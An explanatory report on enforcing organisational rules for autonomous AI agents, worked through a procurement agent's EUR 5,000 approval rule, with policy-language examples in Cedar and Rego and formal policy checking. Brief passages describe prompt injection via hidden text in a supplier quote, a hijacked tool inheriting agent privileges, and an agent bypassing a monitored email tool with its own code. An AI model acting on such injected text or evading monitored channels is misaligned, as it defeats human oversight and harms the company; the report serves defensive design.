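# Enforcing governance requirements for autonomous AI agents through security and network controls

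## How organisations set rules for AI agents and where those rules can be enforced

Governance enforcement for AI agents means turning an organisation's written rules into technical restrictions that can stop an agent from acting. An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, selects at run time which actions to take, and in what order, to finish a task. The rules start as governance requirements, which are rules or goals in ordinary language that an organisation takes from a law, a standard or its own policy, such as "Purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval". An employee can follow this rule as written, but enforcing it in software requires specifying which events count as purchases, where to find the amount and what an approval looks like.

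ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover responsibilities, risk assessment and review. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) points out that they define no policy language or list of actions, so a company can satisfy such a framework while its deployed agent runs without meaningful controls. Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards, so this point applies to their general design rather than to every clause.

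### Agents, workflows and tool calls

Companies automated office work long before language models, mostly with workflows. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a workflow as a process whose steps a programmer has set in code, even if a language model carries out some of them. In an agent, the model directs the process and picks the tools. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and simpler designs elsewhere.

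An auditor can learn what a workflow will do by reading its code, but an agent has no single behaviour to verify, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026). Two runs of the same task may take different steps in a different order, and the number of steps can range from a handful to thousands. The variation comes partly from randomness in the model's output and partly from changes in what the agent reads along the way. An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far on a task, and each result along the path influences its choice of the next step.

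A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to act on the world. It gets this through tool calls, structured requests to an outside system such as a database query, a payment or an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the usual loop:

1. The application sends the model a task and a list of available tools, with the inputs that each tool accepts.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool and a set of arguments, for instance "create purchase order" with a supplier, an item and a price.
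3. The application runs the operation and sends the result back.
4. The model either requests another tool or gives its final answer.

Between the second step and the third, the request has not yet had any effect outside the conversation, so ordinary software can inspect it and refuse to run it, regardless of what led the model to make it. This is the main point at which a company can enforce its rules, but some tools don't offer it. For a few, including web search and a code-execution service, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and usually informs the customer's application only after the call has finished. A company can leave such a tool switched off, but it generally cannot insert its own check between the request and its execution.

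### A procurement agent

Koch's case study concerns a company's procurement agent that searches vendor catalogues, reads contracts, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and emails suppliers. Asked to replace ten broken monitors, the agent might find a framework contract and draft an order within three steps. On another run, it might miss the contract, email four suppliers and wait for their quotes.

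The company in Koch's example requires human approval for purchases above EUR 5,000. The figure is illustrative, and neither ISO nor NIST prescribes one. Some of the company's other requirements for the same agent, such as ranking suppliers fairly, are much harder to check automatically.

### Who does the work

Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) is the work of setting an organisation's rules, judging its risks and showing that it follows laws and rules. In *What is GRC*, Mitchell defines it as the capability to "reliably achieve objectives, address uncertainty, and act with integrity". Mitchell, who founded OCEG, the non-profit that devised the term, stresses that GRC is neither a technology nor a department. Lawyers, finance staff, internal auditors and line managers all take part. For the procurement agent, GRC staff decide that there should be an approval rule and who is accountable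 for it. They give the security engineers a control, which is a concrete measure meant to satisfy the requirement, such as a spending limit, a restricted credential or a log.

Security engineers design and build such measures. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists designing security controls, maintaining firewalls and responding to breaches among their tasks. For the agent, they write the rule in a form that a program can evaluate, decide which credentials the agent receives and place a check in front of the ordering system. NIST's *NICE Framework Work Role Videos*, a catalogue of cybersecurity jobs, has a separate role, systems requirements planning, for translating requirements and security policies into technical solutions. In a company without such a person, whoever configures the agent may have to do this translation.

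Network engineers plan and run the connections between systems. They need a list from the security engineers of the systems the agent must reach, which they turn into two kinds of restriction. Egress control limits the outside destinations a system may contact, so that the agent's server can connect to known suppliers' portals and little else. Segmentation divides the network into zones, so that a program running on that server cannot freely reach the payroll database, for example. The network engineers send their connection logs to the security team, and the logs eventually reach the GRC staff and auditors who must judge whether the control worked.

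These hand-offs are weak spots. Mitchell describes departments that do similar work in different ways and miss risks that fall between them. He attributes this to ordinary business growth rather than foolish managers. With an agent, a misunderstanding between finance and engineering can end up in code that runs on every order.

### From requirement to evidence

The rule goes through five stages between the policy document and a blocked order. Each stage produces something the next one needs.

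| Stage | Output | The approval rule at this stage | Who usually does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A rule in ordinary language | Purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval | Management and GRC staff |
| Control statement | A measure with a scope, a condition and an owner | A budget holder must approve any order above EUR 5,000 before the agent submits it; the head of procurement owns the control | GRC staff with security engineers |
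| Formal rule | A condition that a program can evaluate | If the action is "submit order", the total exceeds 5,000 and no valid approval matches the order, hold it | Security engineers |
| Enforcement point | An action stopped or let through | A gateway in front of the ordering system holds the order | Security and network engineers |
| Evidence | A record that another person can check | A log entry with the order, the verdict, the approver and the time | GRC staff and auditors, using system logs |

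Requirements tend to lose some of their meaning in the upper half of the table. The requirement covers purchases, but the formal rule covers only the action "submit order". If the agent can also commit the company by email, the rule is already narrower than the policy. In the lower half, a correct rule may still fail because an order reaches the supplier by a route without a gateway.

Engineers write the formal rule in a policy language that a program can evaluate, such as Rego, Cedar or Datalog. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses a simpler format, in which each rule is a record with an identifier, the action or tool concerned, the type of rule, the method of evaluation and the resulting action. The framework also separates "hard" controls, which block an action or escalate it to a person, from "soft" controls, which call for judgement in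 context, such as flagging trades in high-risk securities for review. Under this framework, the EUR 5,000 rule is a hard control.

It is also a runtime control, since it allows, denies, delays or escalates an action when the agent attempts it. Many useful controls work earlier. For example, an agent that never received a password for the payment system needs no check on its payments, provided it cannot get the password elsewhere.

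Engineers have to plan for evidence, the last item in the table, before an action runs. In the design described in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), the enforcement point logs each admitted action before forwarding it, and rejects the action if the log write fails. An order could not go through without leaving an entry if the software follows its specification. This first entry records only that the system admitted the order, and a later trace records what the order did.

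### Decision points and enforcement points

Access-control systems use separate components to make decisions and to enforce them. NIST's *Glossary* calls the first a policy decision point, which evaluates the applicable rules and computes a decision, and the second a policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision when a request arrives. When the agent submits an order for EUR 6,200, the decision point compares the total with the limit and returns "needs approval", and the gateway, as the enforcement point, holds the order. The decision point often has to get facts from another component, which NIST calls a policy information point. For this rule, that could be the database of approvals.

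The location of an enforcement point determines what it can check. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 publication on security without automatic trust, compares an enforcement point to an airport checkpoint. Everyone who has passed through is trusted in the boarding area, where the checkpoint can apply no further rules to them. NIST therefore advises moving the check as close as possible to the resource it protects. A check at the ordering system covers each order the procurement agent sends there, which a check at login cannot do.

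Default deny means that the system refuses any action that no rule expressly permits. If the company adds a "pay deposit" tool and nobody writes a rule for it, the agent cannot use the tool. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a missing permission blocks someone's work and they complain the same day. If the system instead allowed everything that no rule prohibits, a missing prohibition could go unnoticed until someone exploited it.

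Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The procurement agent, for example, can read contracts but not change them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide written with the US, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical case, much like Koch's, in which a company ignores this principle. For convenience, the company gives its procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity.

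Complete mediation means that every relevant action passes through an enforcement point before it takes effect. A company that checks orders in its ordering system but lets the agent order through a supplier's website does not have it. It is probably the hardest of these ideas to achieve with agents, because they can find routes that nobody planned. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that bypasses the company's monitored email tool by writing its own function for sending email, though they add that most agents now deployed in companies cannot run code so freely. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* acknowledges that its instrument does not detect actions that an agent triggers under the identity of a script or a person. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a system which checks permissions only at start-up may keep applying an "allow" decision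 that is no longer valid, and recommends a fresh decision for each request.

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's quote might state in white type that finance has already approved all orders from this supplier. The model receives the quote and its employer's instructions as text in the same conversation, and may act on the wrong one. This is one reason why writing the EUR 5,000 rule into the agent's instructions does not enforce it. Kaptein and colleagues accept that such instructions make violations less likely, but they cannot block an action once the model has requested it. A gateway that looks up approvals in the company's own database would still hold the order. It would not help if injected text led the agent to choose a bad supplier for a EUR 4,900 order, which is below the limit.

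### What the approval rule leaves undefined

Before a gateway can enforce a rule that purchases above a certain amount need approval, someone has to define "purchase", "above" and "approval". Finance staff may agree on what these terms mean without ever having written it down. An engineer who doesn't have those definitions has to guess when writing the check, and the gateway then enforces that guess as company policy.

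For a rule on purchases, the check probably belongs when the agent submits an order, because drafting one does not commit the company to anything. But emailing a supplier to go ahead or letting a contract renew may also bind the company. Each of these actions goes through a different tool, and the word "purchase" does not make clear which of them the rule covers.

To apply the word "above", the company must decide which amount to compare with the limit. Ten monitors at EUR 430 each cost EUR 4,300 before tax, which is under the limit, and EUR 5,203 with value-added tax at 21 per cent, which is over it. A quote in dollars needs an exchange rate and a date for that rate. The company must also decide whether the limit applies to each order or to a running total. Two orders of EUR 2,600 would each pass alone but not together, and a check on the total has to take earlier actions into account.

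An approval must come from a person with authority, apply to a particular order and be valid for a set period. If a manager approves EUR 5,100 and the supplier then raises the price to EUR 5,900, the system must be able to determine whether the approval still applies. It also needs provenance, the record of which earlier messages, data and approvals influenced an action, to distinguish a manager's decision from the agent's own report that a manager agreed. The Australian Signals Directorate says system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs a human's approval.

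## Turning a governance requirement into a control that can be checked

The company's finance staff wrote the EUR 5,000 approval rule, so an engineer who is unsure what it means can ask them. Other requirements come from standards, laws and official guidance written by people who have never seen the company's systems. Someone at the company has to work out what these documents require of an agent and how much of that a program can check.

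### What standards and official guidance ask for

An independent body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Neither specifies runtime controls.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but the standards are still being written. NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, through overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adjusted for one kind of system. An August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents that work together.

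AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, is closer to something an engineer could build. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) cite its control B006, "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", along with others on restricting unsafe tool calls, flagging high-risk actions for human review and logging what the agent does. They translate B006 into default deny plus explicit prohibitions. But B006 doesn't define which actions are unauthorised, so the company still has to decide, for example, whether the procurement agent needs permission to email a supplier to accept a quote.

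The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published in May 2026 describes mechanisms in the most detail. Besides a fresh decision for each request, it recommends human approval before any high-impact action. It lists system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions where mistakes have serious consequences. It also advises companies to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies set no monetary limit, so the company has to judge whether a EUR 4,900 order is low-risk. They also warn that the relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

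### What the law requires

Articles 9, 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I lists product-safety laws. An agent that orders monitors probably falls outside both. If the company also let it choose freelancers, the recruitment entry might cover it.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system that runs throughout the life of the AI system. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". They must first try to remove a risk through design, then add controls for what they cannot remove. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set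 beforehand, and the Act lets them choose the thresholds.

High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a log that omitted the name of an order's approver would not violate any explicit requirement in the article, though it might still fail the general duty of traceability.

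*Article 14*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the oversight article, requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and halt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure. The measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. For biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article does not require approval before each action for other systems, so an employee with a stop button may notice a EUR 6,200 order only after the supplier has received it.

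None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market at the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies replace the language model behind an agent fairly often, so whether an existing agent comes under the rules may depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

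US bank regulators have left agents out of their most relevant guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating losses. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software, so neither a bank's procurement agent nor the gateway that checks the agent's orders would count as a model. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers.

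The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that, despite the exclusion, banks' agents remain subject to the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

### Why standards leave the mechanism open

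There are good reasons for a standard not to prescribe how a company should stop an agent. Technology changes faster than standards do. A standard from the early days of chatbots might have required a filter on the model's text, which would do little about a tool call that submits an order. Risks also differ between organisations. The Federal Reserve notes that similar models at two banks may present different risks, and the same is surely true of two purchasing agents when one orders office monitors and the other orders drugs for a hospital. A company may also treat a prescribed mechanism as a formality and, once it has installed the required gateway, stop checking whether orders can bypass it.

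The drawback is that every organisation has to supply the missing detail itself. Joshi and colleagues describe the task as turning a control objective "written in a PDF" into a decision at every action. The EU tried to have that detail written centrally. Its AI Act states general duties and relies on European standards bodies for the technical solutions, and a company that follows the resulting harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The amending regulation cites these delays as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

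A requirement that doesn't specify a mechanism seems easier to defend than one that doesn't specify the result. The minimum log contents for biometric systems show that a law can specify what evidence to keep without choosing a technology. A standard for agents could likewise require the record of every large purchase to identify the person who approved it, and let the company choose the gateway.

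### Koch's translation method

Koch offers a five-step method for filling the gap that is light enough to use in a design review. It starts with a requirement in ordinary language and ends with a control that has a place in the system, a record and an owner.

The team first writes down what the requirement is for, which can settle questions that the wording leaves open. If the purchase approval rule exists to keep spending within budget, the check should probably add up related orders. If it exists to prevent fraud, the approver should not be the person who requested the purchase.

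**Write it as a tuple.** A tuple is an ordered list with a fixed number of places. Koch's has seven:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

The decision δ can be to allow, deny, escalate or rewrite the action, or only to log it. Koch fills in the tuple for one requirement, that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. The last column below does the same for the approval rule.

| Element | Approved-vendor rule | EUR 5,000 rule |
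|---|---|---|
| a: who acts | The procurement agent | The procurement agent |
| x: the action | Create a purchase order | Submit a purchase order |
| r: the resource or outside effect | A vendor record | A commitment to pay a supplier |
| φ: the condition | The vendor is on the approved list | The total is at most EUR 5,000, or a valid approval matches the order |
| δ: the decision | Allow or deny | Allow, or escalate to a budget holder |
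| ε: the evidence | A signed record of the decision | The approval, the approver's identity and the time |
| o: the owner | Procurement | The head of procurement |

If the team cannot fill in part of the tuple, it still has a decision to make. For example, a requirement is not ready to give to an engineer if nobody can say what belongs under φ.

**Scoring the control for runtime enforcement** uses six criteria that indicate whether a program can apply it at the moment of action. The table shows how they apply to the approval rule and to the company's requirement that "supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable".

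| Criterion | Question | Approval above EUR 5,000 | Fair supplier ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Must the company prevent the harm beforehand? | Yes, an order may bind the company at once | Mostly no, bias tends to appear over many rankings |
| Observability | Can a program see the relevant facts before the action? | Yes, the order total and the approval record | Only partly, it sees the scores but not what was left out of them |
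| Determinacy | Is there a crisp rule? | Yes, once someone has defined the terms | No, "fair" has several defensible meanings |
| Judgement | How much social or ethical judgement does the check need? | Little, the approver supplies it | A great deal |
| Reversibility | Is a mistake hard to undo? | Often, cancelling may cost money | Less so, staff can correct a ranking before they order |
| Clarity of evidence | Can a log show what happened and who was responsible? | Yes | Only in part |

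The result is a judgement of high, medium or low. Koch gives no weights and no rule for cases where the criteria conflict. Koch also says that the intervention must be tolerable in practice, a condition the six criteria omit. If nine orders in ten exceeded EUR 5,000, the approval rule would still do well on all six, but managers would spend much of their time approving orders and would soon look for a way around the gateway.

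**The team then assigns the control to a layer.** Besides runtime controls, Koch's method includes design-time controls and assurance. Design-time controls are choices made before the agent runs, such as which tools and credentials it gets. Assurance covers audits, monitoring and incident reviews. A governance layer above these holds the intent, the thresholds and the exceptions. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

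**Naming the evidence and the owner** is a separate step in Koch, even though the tuple already has places for both, because a rule without an owner or attributable logs is hard to audit. In the financial firms that Joshi and colleagues describe, product staff are responsible for the model, engineers for the infrastructure and compliance officers for the policy. When someone challenges a decision, none of these groups can work out who authorised it.

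### The five procurement requirements

Koch's case study assigns the procurement agent's five requirements as follows.

| Requirement | Suitable for runtime enforcement? | Where the control goes | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | Restricted vendor directory at design time; check of the vendor's ID before the agent creates an order | Signed trace of the vendor lookup, decision and order |
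| Purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval | High | Approval gate at runtime | Approval token, requester's identity, time and a log that nobody can alter |
| The agent may access only the systems it needs for procurement | High to medium | Narrow credentials at design time; authorisation of specific tools at runtime | Permissions issued, access logs and refused actions |
| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Ranking design; periodic audit; human review of exceptions | Audit report, explanation template and register of exceptions |
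| Every action that changes something must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Recording at runtime; storage and replay under assurance | Full trace of the actor, tool calls, arguments, results and verdicts |

The approved-vendor rule is one of the simplest such rules, because a program can look up an identifier in a list. One check covers every order if the agent can order only through the company's purchasing tool, but an agent with a web browser and a company credit card could buy from anyone. Koch concludes that runtime controls work best when the design has already narrowed what the agent can do. The check also depends on the list being correct, because it would pass an order to a fraudulent supplier that an employee had approved by mistake.

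The access requirement depends on the word "necessary", which a program cannot interpret. A person has to decide in advance that the agent needs the contract archive but not payroll. Enforcement then means comparing each request with the permissions issued. Those permissions still reflect the person's judgement, which goes out of date as the agent's work changes.

To make an agent's actions attributable and replayable, a system has to log them at runtime, because they can't be logged properly later. An auditor has to replay the recorded trace rather than run the task again, because a second run may take different steps. The trace must include the tool results the agent received as well as the actions it took.

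Supplier ranking is unsuitable for runtime enforcement. If an agent ranks suppliers by price, delivery time and past performance, it may put a new supplier last because that supplier has no past performance. Some procurement managers would call this prudent and others unfair to newcomers, and a gateway has no information that would settle the disagreement. Even a clearly biased method may look harmless in any single ranking, with the bias becoming visible only when someone compares several hundred rankings.

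So the company has to pursue fairness in other ways. Procurement staff can choose the ranking criteria openly and decide how to treat missing data. An auditor can check each quarter whether the agent keeps ranking certain groups of suppliers low without a business reason. Rejected suppliers can contest a ranking only if they have somewhere to complain and an employee has the power to change the result. A gateway can help a little by refusing orders when the ranking has no explanation, but the auditor has to check whether the explanation is true. The agent may place many orders based on a bad ranking before the auditor finds the problem.

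Nobody has tested the method empirically. Koch presents it as a position and a design method, illustrates it with one invented company, and leaves validation on real deployments to future work. We don't know whether two teams would assign the same requirement to the same layer, or whether companies that use the method end up with better controls than companies that don't. A simple first experiment would be to give several teams the same policy document and compare their tuples. For now, the method's appeal is that it makes people answer questions they would otherwise leave to whoever writes the code.

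### Crosswalks and machine-readable catalogues

A company that must meet several standards uses a control crosswalk to avoid building a separate approval gate for each. The crosswalk is a table that matches provisions in one document with related provisions in another, so that one control and one set of evidence can serve them all. For the approval rule, a row might connect B006 in AIUC-1, the cyber agencies' advice on human approval and the dual authorisation control in NIST's SP 800-53.

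A crosswalk can make two provisions look more alike than they are. In NIST's 2024 guide to mapping standards, IR 8477, a plain crosswalk records only that two provisions are related, while a stricter method records whether they are equal, whether they overlap or whether one contains the other. For example, dual authorisation in SP 800-53 requires two authorised individuals to approve an action, but under the company's rule an agent makes the request and one person approves it. The two provisions overlap, and an auditor who read the match as equality would credit the company with a second human approver it doesn't have.

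These tables often live in spreadsheets, where they quickly go out of date. NIST developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) to put the same information into structured files that programs can read, in the common data formats XML, JSON and YAML. The approval rule could pass through OSCAL's main types of file like this:

1. The catalogue contains the text of SP 800-53, including the dual authorisation control. The control has a blank where the organisation names the actions it applies to.
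2. In a profile, the company selects the controls it wants and fills in the blanks, in this case with "submission of purchase orders above EUR 5,000". It also notes that one human approver is enough. An overlay for AI agents could take the same form.
3. A component definition describes the gateway in front of the ordering system and explains how it implements the control.
4. The system security plan covers the procurement agent's whole system and assigns responsibility for the control to the head of procurement.
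5. The assessment results record what an assessor found, for instance that the gateway held a test order of EUR 6,200 until a budget holder approved it.

A program can use these files to list every selected control that lacks an implementation or an owner, and to identify the affected systems when the catalogue changes. It cannot determine from them whether the gateway works, because the component definition is only a description that someone wrote. If an engineer switches the gateway off, the files will still describe it as in place. The files also don't contain the condition that the gateway evaluates, which engineers write separately in a policy language.

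### How a duty shrinks to what a program can measure

Koch proposes judging translated controls partly by "policy fidelity", meaning whether a control preserves the meaning of its objective or has narrowed it to a misleading rule of thumb. This narrowing is rarely deliberate. For example, a team that must show progress on fair supplier ranking may require every ranking to include at least three suppliers, because a program can check the number. The team could then report the next year that all rankings met the fairness control, even if the agent had put the same favoured supplier first every time.

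Logging duties can shrink in a similar way. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was responsible for what, or to oversight that nobody really exercised. The procurement agent's log might show that a manager clicked "approve" at 16:02, but not whether the manager had seen the price or had assumed that a colleague had checked it. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, and regulators may accept less when Article 12 begins to apply.

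Koch's tuple offers little protection against such losses because none of its seven fields records what the control leaves out. The approval rule in the table above still doesn't cover commitments made by email, and a team could complete every field correctly without noticing this gap. An eighth field for the uncovered part of the requirement and its owner would take almost no effort to add and would give auditors a starting point.

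At its worst, the narrowing leaves no runtime control at all, even in a company that follows its management standard faithfully. Suppose the company's AI policy requires approval for large purchases. Its risk register lists "agent exceeds its spending authority", with the treatment "agent instructed to seek approval". A committee reviews the register every year, and an internal auditor confirms that the committee met. If the agent misreads its instructions, nothing stops it from sending an order for EUR 6,200 straight to the supplier without approval.

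A company that builds the gateway can still lose the control later. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial firms, where staff relax confirmation requirements and raise an agent's limits a little at a time, until the agent has far-reaching powers but is still governed as a cautious pilot. For the procurement agent, an engineer might raise the limit in the gateway's settings to EUR 8,000 during a busy month and forget to lower it, while the limit in the policy document is still EUR 5,000. Joshi and colleagues propose making the limit part of the formal policy, so that raising it is a policy change that someone has to authorise and an auditor can trace.

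## Writing the rule in a policy language

Koch's method gives the company a carefully worded condition in English: the order total is at most EUR 5,000, or a valid approval matches the order. An engineer must then write that condition in a policy language so that a program can apply it to every order. XACML expresses policies in XML, and the standards body OASIS published its version 3.0 in 2013. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, and Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). All three can express the approval rule, but they differ in what happens when no rule fits a request, when two rules disagree, or when a fact is missing.

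### How a policy engine evaluates a request

The policy engine is the decision point. When the procurement agent calls the ordering tool, the gateway turns the call into an authorization request, and the engine evaluates it against the company's policies. In Cedar, a request has a principal (whoever is acting), an action, a resource and a context, such as the time of day. The engine returns "allow" or "deny" to the gateway.

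The engine works only with the facts it receives. It has no access to the agent's conversation or the manager's inbox, so the gateway has to supply the order total and any approval. The gateway should take the approval from the company's own database, because prompt injection could plant a false approval in the agent's tool call.

In Cedar, the approval rule might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"procurement",
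  action == Action::"submitOrder",
  resource is PurchaseOrder
)
when {
  resource.totalCents <= 500000 ||
  (resource has approval &&
   resource.approval.maxCents >= resource.totalCents)
};
```

The policy covers order submissions by the procurement agent. Its condition holds if the order total is at most 500,000 cents, or if the order has an approval for at least the total. The symbol `||` means "or", and `has` checks that an approval exists before the policy reads its amount.

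A manager approved the order at EUR 5,100 before the supplier raised the price to EUR 5,900. The gateway sends a request with a total of 590,000 cents and an approval for 510,000. Both parts of the condition are false and no other policy permits the order, so Cedar returns "deny". If a budget holder then approves the new price, the gateway sends the request again with an approval for 590,000 cents, and Cedar returns "allow".

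By writing this comparison, the engineer has decided that an approval never covers a later price increase, even a two-cent one caused by rounding. Finance might want to allow a small tolerance, but nobody will ask them unless the engineer realizes there is a choice to make.

Cedar has no verdict for "ask a person first". The gateway has to treat this particular "deny" as a reason to hold the order and contact a budget holder. Rego can return the third verdict directly:

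```
package procurement

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    input.agent == "procurement"
    input.action == "submit_order"
    cleared
}

decision := "escalate" if {
    input.agent == "procurement"
    input.action == "submit_order"
    not cleared
}

cleared if input.order.total_cents <= 500000
cleared if input.approval.max_cents >= input.order.total_cents
```

A Rego rule holds when every line in its body holds. The two `cleared` rules are alternatives, so an order needs to meet only one of them. The EUR 5,900 order with the old approval meets neither, so the decision is "escalate". With the new approval, the decision is "allow". If the agent tries to delete an order, neither decision rule holds and the default, "deny", applies.

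### Defaults, conflicts and errors

According to its documentation, Cedar denies a request unless a policy permits it, lets one matching `forbid` policy override any number of matching `permit` policies, and skips any policy that causes an error. The order of the policies makes no difference. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's authorizer has this property, denies by default and gives `forbid` priority. If the company adds a policy that forbids orders to unapproved vendors, an order for EUR 4,300 to such a vendor matches both the `permit` policy and the new `forbid` policy, so Cedar denies it.

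Skipping a faulty `permit` policy is harmless because it only removes a reason to allow the request, but skipping a faulty `forbid` policy can let through a request that should be blocked. Suppose the engineer had permitted all orders and then forbidden those above EUR 5,000 unless a field called `approved` is true. If the gateway leaves out that field, the `forbid` policy causes an error, Cedar skips it, and an unapproved order for EUR 6,200 goes through. A schema, which declares the fields that a request may contain, reduces this risk because Cedar's validator rejects a policy that reads an optional field without first checking for it. The version with a single `permit` is still safer, since an error there blocks the order.

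Rego leaves the default decision to the policy author. If the author sets no default and no rule applies, the result is undefined rather than true or false. Styra's *Rego Keyword*, documentation from the company behind OPA, recommends an explicit default for this reason. A gateway that refuses an order only when it receives "false" would let the order through if the result were undefined.

Conflicts in Rego can stop the evaluation. Suppose another team adds a rule that returns "allow" for every order under a framework contract. An unapproved framework order for EUR 8,000 then gets both "allow" and "escalate". A rule of this type can have only one value, so OPA reports an error, as Styra's *eval_conflict_error* explains. The gateway must treat that error as a refusal. Authors can avoid the problem by letting each team's rules add verdicts to a set and writing another rule that ranks them,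 but they must then also get the ranking right.

In XACML, the policy writer explicitly chooses which decision takes priority when rules conflict, by selecting a combining algorithm such as "deny overrides" or "permit overrides" for each group of policies. The same two rules can therefore lead to opposite decisions in two companies that choose different algorithms. A reviewer who reads the rules without checking the algorithm can misjudge what they allow.

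| Situation | XACML | Rego | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | "Not applicable", and the gateway needs a rule for that result | Undefined, unless the author sets a default | Deny |
| Two rules disagree | The chosen combining algorithm settles it | Error for a single-valued rule, otherwise the author's own logic | `forbid` wins |
| A fact is missing | "Indeterminate" or no match, depending on the policy | The condition is undefined | Error, and the engine skips the policy |

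### What a company can prove before deployment

Engineers usually test a policy on sample requests. A test with orders of EUR 4,900 and EUR 5,100 would catch a wrong limit but could miss an error that occurs only when an approval is too low. Cedar also comes with a symbolic compiler, which *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses to check policies against all possible requests at once. The compiler translates the policies into logical formulas. A solver then either proves that a property holds for every request or, in most cases where the property does not hold, produces a counterexample in the form of a specific request that violates it.

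Three types of check are useful here. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, define them with sem(P), the set of requests that a policy P allows, a reference policy R and a set D of requests that the check covers:

- A ceiling limits what the policy may allow: sem(P) ∩ D ⊆ sem(R).
- A floor states what the policy must allow: sem(R) ∩ D ⊆ sem(P).
- A liveness check requires at least one request of a given sort to succeed: sem(P) ∩ sem(R) ∩ D ≠ ∅.

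For the approval rule, a ceiling would exclude every order above EUR 5,000 that lacks sufficient approval. A floor would require the policy to allow smaller orders to approved vendors, so an overcautious engineer could not satisfy the ceiling by blocking every order.

Zhou and colleagues give an example that many readers would get wrong. A company lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must already be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. A natural translation has one `permit` for approved invoices during business hours and another for requests from the corporate network. Both are valid Cedar and look reasonable, but the second omits business hours, so a manager in the office can issue payments at midnight. The ceiling check fails on that request. Adding a `forbid` for all payments outside business hours fixes the policy.

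The same method can compare two versions of a policy. If an engineer raises the limit to EUR 8,000, the solver can return an unapproved order for EUR 7,000 as a case that only the new version allows. A company could require the control's owner to sign off on such a difference, making it harder to raise limits gradually without anyone noticing.

Vatsa and colleagues cite similar analysers for XACML. The common tools for Rego compile the policy, check its style and run tests. This gives weaker assurance because tests cover only the requests that someone thought of.

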